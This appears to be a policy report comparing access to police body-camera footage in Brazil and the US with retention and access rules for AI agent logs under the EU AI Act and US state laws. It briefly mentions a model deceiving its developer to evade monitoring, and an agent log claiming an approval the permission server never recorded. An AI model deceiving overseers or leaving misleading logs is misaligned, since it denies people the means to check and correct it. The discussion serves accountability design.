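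Cameras may also affect arrests in the United States. *Body-worn cameras, police arrests, and bureaucratic discretion* (Headley, Baker and Kang, 2025) covers 697 local police agencies and reports that arrests of Black people fell by about 5.5% after agencies adopted cameras, while arrests of white people did not change significantly. The drop could mean that officers made fewer unjustified arrests or, as in Rocinha, that they did less police work.

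### Taking the switch away from officers

Unlike most American forces, São Paulo's Military Police, the state's uniformed patrol force, introduced cameras in 2020 that record the whole shift. Reported killings by police fell sharply until 2022, then rose as political support for the programme weakened, according to Omega Research Foundation's *Police lethality rises in São Paulo amid declining support for Body-Worn Cameras* (2025). A study by Monteiro and others, cited by Barbosa and colleagues, compared precincts that received cameras at different times and found that the cameras reduced lethal force.

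*Governor Tarcísio grants control of body cameras to police officers* (2024) reported that the state government invited bids in May 2024 for 12,000 cameras that officers would switch on themselves. A control centre could also start them remotely if it noticed an officer breaking the rules. Deaths had already started to rise by then, while the roughly 10,000 cameras in use still recorded continuously. Continuous recording therefore did not prevent the rise, and giving officers control of the cameras probably cannot explain why it began.

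On 9 December 2024, the president of Brazil's Supreme Court, Luís Roberto Barroso, ordered São Paulo state to keep continuous recording on police body cameras, according to Congresso em Foco's *Câmeras corporais da PM de SP devem gravar de forma ininterrupta*. Expresso Carioca's *STF define regras para uso de câmeras corporais pela PM* reported that on 26 December he limited compulsory camera use to large operations, raids in vulnerable communities and responses to attacks on officers. The force had about 80,000 officers, so most could not have worn a camera anyway. The court told the state to prioritize areas with the most police killings (STF, 2024).

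A third option is to start the camera automatically. *Hands Off* (Moreno, 2026), a Princeton undergraduate thesis, studied American police departments that had adopted a holster sensor, which starts the camera when an officer draws a weapon. Use of force fell by 36% to 44% after adoption, while ordinary cameras had no significant effect. Arrest rates did not change, so officers do not seem to have simply done less police work.

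This is the most direct recent evidence that removing the officer's choice matters, but the study was not a randomised trial. Departments that buy such sensors may also be tightening supervision. Moreno also found that these departments uploaded 52% to 95% more videos per encounter. Officers draw weapons in only a small share of encounters, so an increase that large suggests other recording habits changed too.

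### Deterrence as a chain of probabilities

Recording is only the first step towards a penalty. Someone also has to keep the footage, a person or body with the power to act has to obtain it, and they have to act on it. The chance that misconduct on camera leads to a penalty is the product of four probabilities, each of which assumes that the previous step has happened:

P(penalty) = P(recorded) × P(kept) × P(obtained) × P(acted on)

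Suppose officers use unjustified force 1,000 times. They record 50% of these incidents, the department keeps 90% of the recordings, someone able to act obtains 40% of those, and 30% of the recordings obtained lead to a penalty. The result is 54 penalties, or 5.4% of incidents. The table shows how this result changes if officers record more incidents or if people able to act obtain more of the recordings. All the numbers are invented.

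| Illustrative case | Recorded | Kept | Obtained | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 500 | 450 | 180 | 54 |
| Officers record everything | 1,000 | 900 | 360 | 108 |
| Investigators obtain 90% of kept footage | 500 | 450 | 405 | about 122 |
| Both | 1,000 | 900 | 810 | 243 |

In this example, recording everything doubles the number of penalties, but the officer still has about a 90% chance of avoiding one. The overall probability of a penalty can't be higher than the probability of the least likely step. If only 30% of obtained footage leads to action, even perfect recording, storage and access would produce at most 300 penalties. A force that withholds or delays its footage reduces the probability of the third step, access, however well its officers record.

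Officers can consider how footage might be used when they decide whether to record. An officer who expects investigators to see everything has more reason to leave the camera off. Easier access could therefore reduce recording unless the department also checks for missing videos and penalises officers for them. Officers act on the risk they perceive, which may explain how cameras in Santa Catarina could reduce the use of force while recording so little. Witnesses and medical records can also lead to penalties, even without footage.

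The same calculation applies to an AI agent's log. Its operator can prevent the first step by turning logging off, or the second by deleting the log.

### Footage is useful even if it deters nobody

Police have good reasons to keep cameras even if the cameras do not reduce the use of force. Police Chief Magazine's *Body-Worn Cameras Then and Now* (2025) describes them as a widely accepted tool for evidence collection and accountability. Surveys reviewed by Lum and colleagues found that officers tend to like cameras once they use them, mostly because footage protects them from false or one-sided complaints. Lum and colleagues also suggest using footage for coaching and training, which a department can do without showing it to anyone outside.

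The Santa Catarina trial supports part of this case. Officers filed more complete reports when a camera was present, and reports of domestic violence rose by 69%, from a base of 1.6% of dispatches. Barbosa and colleagues think officers took more care when video could help a prosecution. In Washington, however, Yokum and colleagues found no detectable effect on court outcomes, although they could track only the charges officers made at arrest.

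*Body Cams and Legal Professionals*, a study of São Paulo's justice system, found that recordings could serve as evidence and give lawyers grounds to dispute a case, but that judges sometimes disregarded them. Courts still relied heavily on the police account, and there was no standard procedure for requesting video.

Footage that police hold themselves can therefore help with training and routine prosecutions. It is less convincing as a way to clear an officer of wrongdoing if the force can withhold damaging footage, because the public has to trust that the force would also have disclosed the video if it had shown misconduct. This hurts officers who did nothing wrong.

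## What happens when people outside the force need the footage?

People who investigate police misconduct usually depend on footage that someone else holds. American cities and states give them different ways to get it. In New York, a watchdog asks the police for each recording. In North Carolina, a judge decides who may have a copy. In Chicago, a civilian agency publishes footage. California, Colorado and the city of Akron set deadlines for the police to publish it. In Minneapolis, investigators shared evidence voluntarily until federal agencies stopped in January 2026. The state then sued those agencies.

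Most of these arrangements leave custody with the police and change who can see the footage or who can publish it.

| Arrangement | Custody | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| A watchdog asks (New York) | Stays with the police | The watchdog sees what the police provide | Not affected |
| Investigators negotiate and sue (Minneapolis) | Federal agencies; the state received some of the evidence in July 2026 | Depends on federal cooperation | Not affected |
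| A judge decides (North Carolina) | Stays with the police | The police decide who may view it, and a judge can overrule them | Only a judge can authorise it |
| An outside body publishes (Chicago) | The police keep the originals | The outside body uses the footage in its own investigations | The outside body, normally within 60 days |
| A fixed deadline (California, Colorado, Akron) | Stays with the police | Open to anyone after publication | The police must publish, with exceptions |

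### A watchdog that has to ask

New York's Civilian Complaint Review Board investigates complaints against NYPD officers, but it cannot search their footage. It sends a request to the NYPD, which looks for the video and decides what to hand over. ProPublica reported that the department sometimes told the board no footage of an incident existed, and the board later learned otherwise. In one such case, an officer told investigators that her camera had been on.

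The board has few ways to check such an answer, which is often plausible because many of the department's dispatches have no video on file.

At other times the NYPD acknowledged having footage but refused to share it. In one case, an officer slammed a young man into the pavement, and he went to hospital with a brain bleed. Seven officers' cameras recorded parts of the incident, but the department withheld almost all the footage because some of it showed a minor's face. Privacy is a weak reason to keep video from a city agency investigating the injury.

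Under a 2019 agreement, the board's investigators could watch NYPD staff search the storage system, but the department limited how they could use what they saw. For example, if an investigator noticed abuse unrelated to the complaint, the board could not open a case about it. The pandemic then disrupted these joint searches.

In 2021 the city's inspector general for the NYPD, Philip Eure, whose office is outside the department, recommended giving the board direct access to footage, which oversight agencies in several other cities already had. The NYPD rejected the idea, saying that it had dealt with its backlog of requests and that the inspector general had relied on outdated information. It also said the board "already has access" to the footage, although investigators still had to request each video.

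In a 2020 analysis, the board found that investigators were far more likely to reach a firm conclusion, for or against the officer, when they could watch body-camera video. This may be partly because incidents with video are also easier to investigate in other ways.

Delays in getting footage can also end a disciplinary case. The board did not receive the video of Kawaski Trawick's killing until the NYPD had finished its own investigation, more than a year and a half after he died. New York normally allows 18 months to bring disciplinary charges against an officer. An NYPD trial judge later found that the board had charged the two officers too late, and in 2024 the police commissioner decided not to discipline them.

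The board still lacks the direct access that the court-appointed monitor has. Watchdogs elsewhere can also lose access they already have. Vincent and Corey (2026), in *Is Detroit's police oversight board losing its power?*, reported in September that Detroit's board was losing access to evidence it needs to hold officers accountable.

### Investigators shut out in Minneapolis

The New York board is a city agency with limited powers. The investigators in Minneapolis had search warrants and could bring criminal charges, but they still could not get the evidence.

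In December 2025 the US Department of Homeland Security sent thousands of immigration agents to Minnesota in an operation called Metro Surge. Agents shot three people in Minneapolis the following month. On 7 January Jonathan Ross, an agent of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), killed Renee Good, 37, in her car. On 14 January another agent wounded Julio Cesar Sosa-Celis at his home. On 24 January agents killed Alex Pretti, a 37-year-old intensive care nurse, in the street.

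The Minnesota Bureau of Criminal Apprehension, a state agency, normally investigates police shootings in the state, including those by federal officers. It led the investigations of two shootings by US marshals or their task forces, in 2019 and 2021, and federal authorities cooperated in the second. State of Minnesota's *Complaint* (2026), which began a federal lawsuit on 24 March, describes how that cooperation ended. It is one side's account, but it gives dates and names that the federal government can dispute in court.

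On the morning Good died, the FBI agreed to a joint investigation, so state investigators let federal agents take her car, the shell casings and the gun, expecting to examine them later. FBI agents told them they could join the interviews with the officers involved, then withdrew the offer less than an hour later. By that evening, the US attorney for Minnesota had ruled out any joint investigation or sharing of evidence. The state says it would have secured the evidence differently if it had known it would be shut out.

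A week later, state and federal investigators again interviewed witnesses together, this time to the Sosa-Celis shooting, until an FBI supervisor stopped the collaboration. Unlike before, the state obtained a search warrant before leaving the scene. Its investigators collected several pieces of evidence that night and more over the following days, but they did not get the gun or the agents' names.

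After Pretti's death, federal officers physically blocked state investigators from the scene, even when the investigators returned with a judge's warrant. A court ordered federal agencies not to destroy evidence. Such an order protects the integrity of a record but doesn't give outsiders access to it.

In February the FBI refused to share its evidence. According to the State of Minnesota, the FBI told the state bureau on 18 March that it had orders to give the evidence on Good's killing only to the inspector general of Homeland Security, a watchdog inside the department whose agent had shot her. Minnesota had a search warrant for Good's car, which it believed was in an FBI storage facility, wrapped in plastic and never examined.

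#### Why the state could not simply subpoena the evidence

A state prosecutor who wants records from a private company can usually get a subpoena, a legal order to produce them. Federal courts have held that state courts cannot enforce a subpoena against a federal agency, so the state must instead file a request under the agency's rules, known as Touhy regulations after a 1951 Supreme Court case. The agency decides whether to agree, and the state can ask a federal court to review a refusal.

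So the monitored agency is the first to decide whether to release evidence against its own officers. Minnesota argues that the regulations only set a procedure and give agencies no new right to withhold evidence. The regulations also let agencies share evidence with state investigators without a formal request. The state says the two departments never answered most of its requests and denied the rest.

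The federal government disputed the state's authority to investigate. Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem said Minnesota had no jurisdiction over Good's death, and President Donald Trump said there would be no cooperation because the state's officials were "crooked". An agency may have good reason to protect an informant or a surveillance method, and the Touhy rules allow for that. Minnesota says these refusals had no such reason and came from a general policy that senior officials imposed after local FBI agents had agreed to cooperate. State law also keeps evidence in open investigations confidential, so giving it to state investigators would not have made it public.

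#### What Minnesota could do with other evidence

Bystanders had filmed Pretti's death. Officials described him as an armed man intent on harming agents, and Noem called him a domestic terrorist. He had brought a gun with him, but the bystanders' videos showed only a phone in his hand. No footage has since emerged of him brandishing a weapon or attacking agents just before they shot him, according to *Alex Pretti's parents say federal government is shielding agents* (Biesecker and VanCleave, 2026).

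Security engineers might call the bystanders a second writer, meaning someone outside the monitored party's control who separately records the same events. Their videos let the public check the official account within hours. But the videos could not supply everything a prosecutor needs, because the agents wore masks and no bystander could record what the agents later told federal investigators.

The Sosa-Celis case went further without federal help. Federal prosecutors first charged Sosa-Celis with attacking the agent who shot him, but they dropped the case on 12 February because new evidence was "materially inconsistent" with the allegations. In May the county prosecutor, Mary Moriarty, charged an ICE agent, Christian Castro, with assault and with falsely reporting a crime. Prosecutors say Castro fired through the front door of a house and hit Sosa-Celis in the thigh, according to ABC News'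 *Minnesota prosecutors obtain long withheld evidence in protest shooting deaths* (2026). A month earlier, Moriarty had charged another ICE agent, Gregory Donnell Morgan Jr., with pointing his gun at two people in a car on a highway.

Moriarty brought both cases before the federal government handed over its evidence in July. In the Sosa-Celis case, the early search warrant probably helped by giving the state its own physical evidence. But missing evidence could still matter at trial. It may also be easier to charge an agent over a wound than over a killing, where the defence is likely to rely on what the agent perceived in a few seconds.

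Castro's case also shows that a monitored party can be willing to punish one of its own people while still refusing to let outsiders see its records. Federal prosecutors considered charging him with civil rights violations but declined, according to MPR News' *Feds decline to charge ICE agent in Minneapolis shooting* (2026). Days later, ABC News' *ICE agent faces federal charges for allegedly lying about Minneapolis shooting* (2026) reported, citing sources, that he faced federal charges over his account of the shooting.

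#### Access that stopped again

The lawsuit led to negotiations, and at the end of June both sides asked the judge to postpone the case's deadlines while they talked. On 13 July the Hennepin County Attorney's Office (2026) announced that the state had received hard drives of previously withheld evidence on all three shootings, as well as Good's car and some other physical evidence. The state gave federal prosecutors its own files in return. ABC News reported that the material included hours of body-camera video. Moriarty said the state now had "all the evidence".

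This was just over six months after Good's death, and the state still had not received everything. By mid-October federal agencies had stopped sharing evidence again, which slowed the state's review of all three shootings, according to *Metro Surge shootings* (Pofahl, 2026). *Trump administration stopped sharing evidence in Good and Pretti killings* (Schoenbaum, 2026) reported that the state was still seeking recordings of key interviews and the phones of the officers involved in the two killings.

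The second halt did less damage than the first because Minnesota already had the hard drives. Federal officials could stop sending new evidence, but they could no longer stop state investigators from watching the video they had. The New York board's joint searches didn't provide this protection, because an investigator who watches a recording on someone else's system can lose access to it at any time.

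Moriarty's office had not decided by 19 September whether to charge anyone over the deaths of Good and Pretti. Sledge (2026), in *Decision on Charging Renee Good and Alex Pretti's Killers Looms Over Minneapolis*, reported that the decision would probably fall to the winner of the election to succeed her. One candidate, Cedrick Frazier, campaigned on the slogan "Prosecute ICE". The delay has helped turn a decision about evidence into an election issue, so the agents' lawyers can argue that any charges are political.

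Pretti's parents said in October that the federal government had given them no substantive information in nine months. The Justice Department told Reuters that any communication with relatives comes at a later stage, such as an indictment (Harte, 2026, *Parents of Alex Pretti slam Trump administration for withholding evidence*).

### When a judge decides

In North Carolina, police need a judge's order to release body-camera footage, even when they want to publish it. The state's body-camera law, in force since October 2016, defines release as giving someone a copy of a recording, and disclosure as letting someone watch or listen to it. Police can decide on disclosure themselves, but only to people who appear in the recording and their representatives. If police refuse, those people can go to court.

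Anyone can ask a judge to release a recording. The judge considers whether there is a compelling public interest, whether the footage contains highly sensitive personal information, and whether release would endanger someone, damage a reputation or threaten a fair trial. The police force, the officers in the recording and the district attorney can all object.

Supporters of this system can point out that a judge has no stake in how the footage makes the police look, hears from both sides, and has to apply the same standards to flattering and embarrassing video. But the person who wants the footage must file a case and may need a lawyer. Until someone goes to court, the force can keep the footage private by doing nothing.

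The killing of Andrew Brown Jr. in Elizabeth City shows how little footage a court may release. Sheriff's deputies shot Brown, a 42-year-old Black man, in his car on 21 April 2021. Officials first showed his family about 20 seconds of video. A week after the shooting, a judge refused news organisations' requests to release the footage but allowed relatives to see part of it. In May the district attorney held a press conference to announce that he would not charge the deputies, and he played excerpts from their cameras. Although a judge controlled release, the public saw footage that a prosecutor had chosen to support his decision, and not the full recordings.

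The legislature changed the law later that year for recordings of deaths and serious injuries. When an injured person or a dead person's representative asks to see one, the force must take the request to court within three business days. The judge then has seven business days to review the footage and rule. The change sets no similar deadline for releasing footage to the public.

In known cases, publication took from 24 days for the Daniel Turcios footage in Raleigh to about nine months for the Greensboro video. Most of these cases came to light because someone obtained the video, so they can't show how often judges grant petitions. A reliable success rate would require a count of every petition in the state's courts, including those that judges rejected or people abandoned.

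### When an outside body publishes

Chicago's rule came from a case in which the city withheld a video for 13 months. In October 2014 Officer Jason Van Dyke shot 17-year-old Laquan McDonald 16 times. Officers said McDonald had moved towards them with a knife, but a police car's dashboard camera showed him walking away. The city published the video in November 2015 after a judge ordered its release. Prosecutors charged Van Dyke with murder the same day, and a jury convicted him of second-degree murder in 2018.

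In 2016 Chicago adopted a policy of publishing video, audio and initial police reports of serious incidents within 60 days. The policy covers shootings and other force that causes death or serious injury. The Civilian Office of Police Accountability, which replaced an earlier oversight agency in 2017, investigates these incidents and posts the material on its own website. Police or prosecutors can ask for a delay of up to 30 days, but they must explain why.

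The police department still runs the cameras and stores the recordings, but the civilian office chooses which excerpts to publish and when. This matters because the office has less reason than the department to protect the officers. When police shot and killed Dexter Reed after a traffic stop in March 2024, the office published footage 19 days later. It said Reed appeared to have fired first, wounding an officer, and that four officers had then fired about 96 shots in 41 seconds. The office reported both facts, although a police department might have emphasised the first and a campaign group the second.

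Offices outside the police force can also be slow to release footage. After an officer killed 13-year-old Adam Toledo in March 2021, the civilian office first said that laws protecting juveniles prevented it from publishing the video. It later changed its position and released the footage 17 days after his death.

The policy also leaves out many incidents that could embarrass the police. In February 2019 officers raided the wrong home and handcuffed Anjanette Young, a social worker, while she was naked. Nobody died or suffered a serious physical injury, so the 60-day rule did not apply. The police refused her request for the video, and she obtained it through a lawsuit. City lawyers then tried to stop a television station from broadcasting it.

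New York's state attorney general plays a similar role after some deaths. In August 2026, while still investigating, her office published body-camera footage of a police encounter after which a Brooklyn man died, according to BKReader's *AG James Releases Body-worn Footage After Brooklyn Man Dies Following Police Encounter*. The city's police therefore do not control every release, although the complaints board still has to ask them for video.

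#### Did cameras change the findings on complaints?

Chicago also provides evidence about what investigators do with footage once they have it. Suat Çubukçu, Nusret Sahin, Erdal Tekin and Volkan Topalli studied this in *Body-Worn Cameras and Adjudication of Citizen Complaints of Police Misconduct* (2021). The police department introduced cameras district by district, so the researchers could compare how complaints ended before and after cameras arrived in each district, using districts that did not yet have them to estimate what would have happened without cameras.

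Investigators in Chicago mark a complaint "sustained" if the evidence supports it and "not sustained" if there is too little evidence to decide. After officers began wearing cameras, significantly fewer complaints ended as "not sustained" and significantly more ended as "sustained". Investigators' tendency to close cases for lack of evidence had also differed by the complainant's race, but that gap faded after cameras were introduced.

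The experiments on whether cameras change officers' conduct gave weak or mixed results, but the Chicago study suggests that footage can help settle complaints.

The department did not assign cameras at random, so districts that received them early may have differed in other ways. Chicago also replaced its oversight agency while the department was still introducing cameras. That change affected every district at once, so it should not distort comparisons between districts, but it makes results from the last districts to receive cameras harder to interpret. The study also had no comparison group in which police investigated the same complaints without an outside agency, so it cannot separate the effect of having video from the effect of giving it to civilian investigators.

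### When the law sets a deadline

A deadline leaves the police in charge of publication but limits how long they can wait. Since July 2019, California has set one for recordings of incidents in which an officer fires at someone or uses force that causes death or serious injury. The police may normally withhold these recordings for no more than 45 days. They can wait up to a year if release would substantially interfere with an investigation, and longer only if they show this by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding legal standard. They must give their reasons in writing to the person who asked for the footage.

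Colorado's law is stricter in some ways. After a complaint of misconduct, a force must release all unedited footage of the incident within 21 days of a request. It can delay until day 45 if publication would substantially interfere with an active investigation. Because the law specifies unedited footage, a judge could order police in Aurora to publish more than their edited video of Kilyn Lewis's death. Colorado's deadline can also apply to less serious misconduct if someone complains, whereas California's covers the most serious incidents.

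Akron's one-week deadline is the shortest of the three. The city met it after the killing of Jayland Walker, publishing the video in six days. In November 2022, voters amended the city charter to require the release of footage of police using serious force. The council cannot repeal a charter provision on its own, so the rule is harder to undo than a mayor's policy.

Short deadlines leave less time for interviews and redaction, and mistakes made in a hurry can expose a witness or a child. But short deadlines also reduce the time an official account can circulate before anyone can check it. A long deadline with a broad exception for investigations may achieve little, since nearly every police killing leads to one. The exceptions in California and Colorado at least require a force to explain how publication would interfere with the investigation, and a court can reject the explanation.

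Enforcing a deadline matters as much as its length, as the NYPD's record under its 2020 deadline showed. A statute gives people a right they can enforce in court, though someone must still pay for the lawsuit and wait for a ruling.

Colorado's law also allows investigators and civil courts to infer that missing footage would have shown misconduct if an officer failed to turn on a camera or tampered with the footage when the law required a recording. This inference does not apply in a criminal case against the officer. Because a gap can count against them, officers and forces have a reason to record even when nobody else can operate the camera.

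### Outsiders can delay footage too

In Maryland, the Independent Investigations Division, part of the state attorney general's office, investigates deaths involving police. The division also publishes the body-camera footage, typically within 20 days, but in July 2026 it held back video of a fatal chase.

On 9 June a sheriff's deputy in Harford County pursued a car for 96 seconds after its driver refused to stop. Police said the car hit four others at a junction and caught fire. The driver was trapped inside and died, and two other people went to hospital. On 8 July Maryland's Independent Investigations Division (IID) announced that it would delay releasing the footage to confirm the driver's identity and conduct interviews, according to WCBM's *IID delays release of body-worn camera footage* (2026).

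Both reasons are credible. A fire can make identification difficult, and police forces also cite unfinished investigations when they withhold footage of their own officers. Either way, a family waits just as long for the video. But the division does not employ the deputy and would not have to pay damages if the footage showed that he had acted recklessly, so it has less to gain from the delay. An independent publisher can still be slow, cautious or short of staff, so it needs a deadline too.

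## Who must keep the logs of AI agents, and who can demand them?

Laws on police footage mostly govern who may see recordings the police already have, while legislators are still deciding which AI agents must produce records. The most detailed rules are in the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. From December 2027 at the earliest, it will require some AI systems to be capable of logging, and the companies that make and use them to keep the logs for at least six months. In the United States, the new state laws on advanced AI require companies to report serious incidents, but people who want the logs usually have to go to court.

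Under the Act, a "provider" is a company that puts an AI system on the market under its own name, and a "deployer" is an organisation that uses one. These are roughly the developer and the operator, although a provider may have bought its model from another company.

### Which agents the EU rules cover

The logging duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. Whether an agent is high-risk depends on its use, since the Act has no separate category for agents. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as sorting job applications, assessing creditworthiness, deciding who gets public benefits, and some police and border work. Annex I lists product-safety laws, and AI can be high-risk if it is a safety component of a product those laws cover, such as a medical device or a lift.

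An agent that ranks job applicants is therefore normally high-risk, but the hotel's booking agent is not, even though it can send money to the wrong guest. Most coding agents and office assistants also fall outside the category. For agents outside it, logging is only good practice. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) list auditability among ten principles for managing agents, but those principles are voluntary.

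A system with an Annex III use can also fall outside the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only performs a narrow clerical task. The developer makes that judgement itself, but it must document its reasons, and authorities can ask to see them.

An operator can also turn an ordinary agent into a high-risk one. An employer that uses a general office agent to screen applicants has probably changed the system's intended purpose. If so, the employer takes on the developer's legal duties, including logging. The original developer must help with documents and technical access, unless it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. This exception gives developers a reason to rule out such changes in their terms.

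### What the log must contain

Under the European Commission's *Article 12*, high-risk systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended Act, shows that the log must cover events that help identify risks or major changes to the system, help monitor it after sale, and help the operator supervise its use.

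The Act lists specific log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a street camera against a database. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input produced a match and who checked the result. For an agent that ranks job applicants, Article 12 leaves open whether the log must include the details of each tool call, the model's written reasoning or the name of the person who approved a decision.

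A hypothetical case in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows why those details matter. A firm states that a person approves every external email its agent sends. For one email, the agent's log shows that a user clicked to confirm, but the server that issues permissions has no record of a matching approval. The agent's log alone would have supported the firm's statement, but the missing approval contradicts it if the server's log is complete.

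Article 12 also requires only that a system be able to keep logs, and a system can meet that requirement with logging switched off, like a body camera that the officer never turns on. The Act addresses this indirectly by requiring operators to follow the developer's instructions for use, which must explain, where relevant, how to collect, store and interpret the logs. An operator that turned logging off against those instructions would break the Act, but a breach would be much harder to show if the instructions made logging optional.

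### How long companies must keep it

Article 19 requires developers to keep the logs that their high-risk systems generate, and the European Commission's *Article 26* requires the same of operators. Both groups must keep the logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Financial institutions keep the logs with the records that financial law requires.

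The Act's six-month period for keeping logs is much longer than the 30 days for which Anthropic normally keeps commercial customers' data, but it is shorter than other periods in the Act. Developers must keep technical documentation for ten years, and the AI Office, the European Commission's enforcement body, has five years to penalise an infringement. If an agent wrongly rejects a job applicant in January and the applicant first suspects this in September, the employer may already have deleted the log. The applicant would then have to argue that six months was too short for a recruitment system.

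### What "under their control" leaves to contract

Developers and operators must keep logs only "to the extent such logs are under their control", and neither article defines the phrase. If a developer runs the recruitment agent as an online service and stores the logs on its own servers, the developer must keep them. If the employer runs the software on its own machines and sends no logs back to the developer, the employer must keep them. If each has a copy, each must keep its own. Logs in rented cloud storage probably count as under the customer's control, because the customer decides when to delete them, as police forces do with footage on Axon's servers.

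Dai and colleagues found that the model supplier's copy of the traffic can reveal tool calls that a harness failed to save. But the duties in Articles 19 and 26 fall on the developer and operator of a high-risk system, so they don't cover a company that only supplies the developer with a model.

Instead, Article 25 requires a written agreement between the supplier and the developer, covering the information, technical access and other help that the developer needs to comply. The agreement could require the model company to keep its copy for six months, or let it keep nothing as long as the developer can meet its duties from its own log. The AI Office may publish model terms, but companies don't have to use them. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt from the agreement unless they supply a general-purpose model. That exemption can cover an open-source harness, which is the software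 that writes the log.

Developers can also determine who must keep an agent's logs by choosing where to store them. Storing every log on the customer's machine protects the customer's privacy, and it also means the developer has no logs to keep or hand over.

### Who can demand a log in Europe

Developers must give a national authority access to the logs under their control if it makes a reasoned request. The Act doesn't set this specific requirement for operators, but they have a general duty to cooperate. It also extends the ordinary powers of EU product-safety law to operators, so authorities can, for example, demand their documents and inspect their premises.

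*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act in July, gave the AI Office more detailed powers. They cover most AI systems developed by the same company or corporate group as the underlying model, which would include a model company's own agents. They also cover AI built into very large online platforms. The office's inspectors can enter business premises in the EU, copy data and seal records, although national law may require a judge's permission first. The office can also order a company to keep any data the office needs to check compliance. A company that refuses an inspection faces penalties of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover for each day.

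National authorities still supervise other operators. If an employer buys an agent from a model company, the AI Office supervises the seller and a national authority supervises the employer. Each regulator may need the part of the record held by the party the other supervises.

The AI Office may use what it collects only to enforce the Act, so its powers do little to help the rejected applicant. Anyone can complain to an authority, but none of these articles gives the person affected a right to see the log. Equality bodies can obtain documents that companies keep under the Act, but only through the supervising authority, which requests them from the company if necessary. Applicants can use data protection law to ask for their own personal data, which may include parts of a log. An EU directive lets courts order companies to disclose evidence about defective products, including software, sold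 after 9 December 2026. It covers harm such as injury and damaged property, so it probably would not help someone who lost a job opportunity.

After a serious incident, the developer of a high-risk system must report it to the authorities within 15 days, or 10 if someone has died. The developer then investigates its own system. Until it has told the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes, but this rule does not mention the logs. An operator that discovers a serious incident must inform the developer first and then the authorities. This order is sensible because the developer may need to fix the same fault for other customers, but it also gives early warning to a company that could be to blame.

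### Later dates and unfinished standards

The logging duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III uses and a year later for Annex I products. The July regulation moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It did not postpone the AI Office's powers, so the office can already order a company to retain data, for instance during an investigation into a banned use of AI, even though the company has no general duty to keep logs yet.

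A high-risk system already on the market when the duties start is exempt until its developer significantly changes its design. A recruitment agent launched in November 2027 could therefore run for years without meeting Article 12, though the exemption may end sooner in practice because agents change often and replacing the underlying model might count as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. For Annex I products, the Commission can limit the logging duties where another product law gives equivalent protection. The amendment moved machinery out of the Act's main requirements, and the Commission must add matching requirements, including on keeping logs, to machinery law by August 2028.

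Two standards are meant to supply the detail that Article 12 lacks. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard on logging by AI systems, and prEN 18229-1 is a draft European standard on logging, transparency and human oversight. A company that follows a European standard is presumed to comply with the Act, but only once the EU has listed the standard in its Official Journal. According to Zhao, standards bodies were still drafting guidance on logging in September 2026, and none of the drafts Zhao could read specified which records would settle a particular claim about an agent.

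Zhao examined a draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet. The draft requires tamper-evident audit records with at least seven fields. These include the action an agent requested, but not details an investigator may need, such as the recipient. A log with only those fields would show that the hotel's agent asked for a refund, but not which Ward received it.

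### Incident reports in California and New York

California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, applies to developers of the models trained with the most computing power. They must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them, and must alert an authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Reportable incidents include a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring, outside a test, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report.

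Neither law requires anyone to keep the everyday logs of deployed agents. Under SB 53's retention rule, a developer that blacks out parts of a published safety document must keep the full version for five years. Ordinary operators, such as the hotel, have no duties under either law. But California can require AI records to be kept, as it did in SB 524, which makes police keep the first AI-written draft of a report.

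An incident report is the company's own account, and a regulator needs the underlying log to check it. Reporting deadlines depend on when the company learns of an incident, so a company that records little may discover fewer incidents and have less to report.

### Getting logs through the courts

In an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents and data from the other, a process called discovery. Federal rules cover anything in a party's "possession, custody, or control". Courts generally take this to include data that a party has a legal right to obtain from someone else, so an operator usually can't refuse just because its logs sit on a cloud company's servers. A party can also subpoena a company outside the case, such as the model's developer. The judge can refuse requests that cost too much for what is at stake, and can forbid the parties from publishing what they receive.

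A company must preserve relevant logs once it reasonably expects a lawsuit. Until then, it can usually delete them on its normal schedule. If a company loses logs it should have kept and nothing can replace them, the court can order steps to repair the harm to the other side. Before telling the jury to presume the logs were unfavourable, the court must find that the company meant to deprive the other side of them.

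This rule covers data that once existed. An operator that never turned logging on has lost no data, so the rule gives it little reason to start. Colorado's body-camera law is stricter because it lets investigators and civil courts hold a failure to record against the officer.

Courts can override a company's deletion schedule, as one did in the *New York Times*' copyright case against OpenAI. In May 2025 a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations that users had chosen to delete. The duty to keep new logs ended that September. The order preserved evidence but reduced the privacy of many people who had nothing to do with the case.

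Discovery is slow and expensive, and few people would sue over a £240 refund. Many consumer contracts also send disputes to private arbitration, where the parties usually have less access to each other's records.

### No duty to use an outside holder

None of these laws requires a company to leave its logs with an independent custodian. EU law requires developers and operators to keep logs, and these are the two parties an agent's log is most likely to incriminate. Some technical drafts call for independent custody, but they have no legal force.

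The AI Act doesn't explicitly require tamper-evident logs either. Its cybersecurity article requires high-risk systems to resist interference by unauthorised outsiders, but it doesn't stop a log's owner from editing it. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence*, grade evidence from 0 to 3 by who could have altered it undetected. A log under the developer's control scores 1, because it is protected only against the agent. A log can score 2 only if an outsider witnesses a digest of its records, so that later changes can be detected. A company could apparently satisfy Articles 12 and 19 with a log that scores 1.

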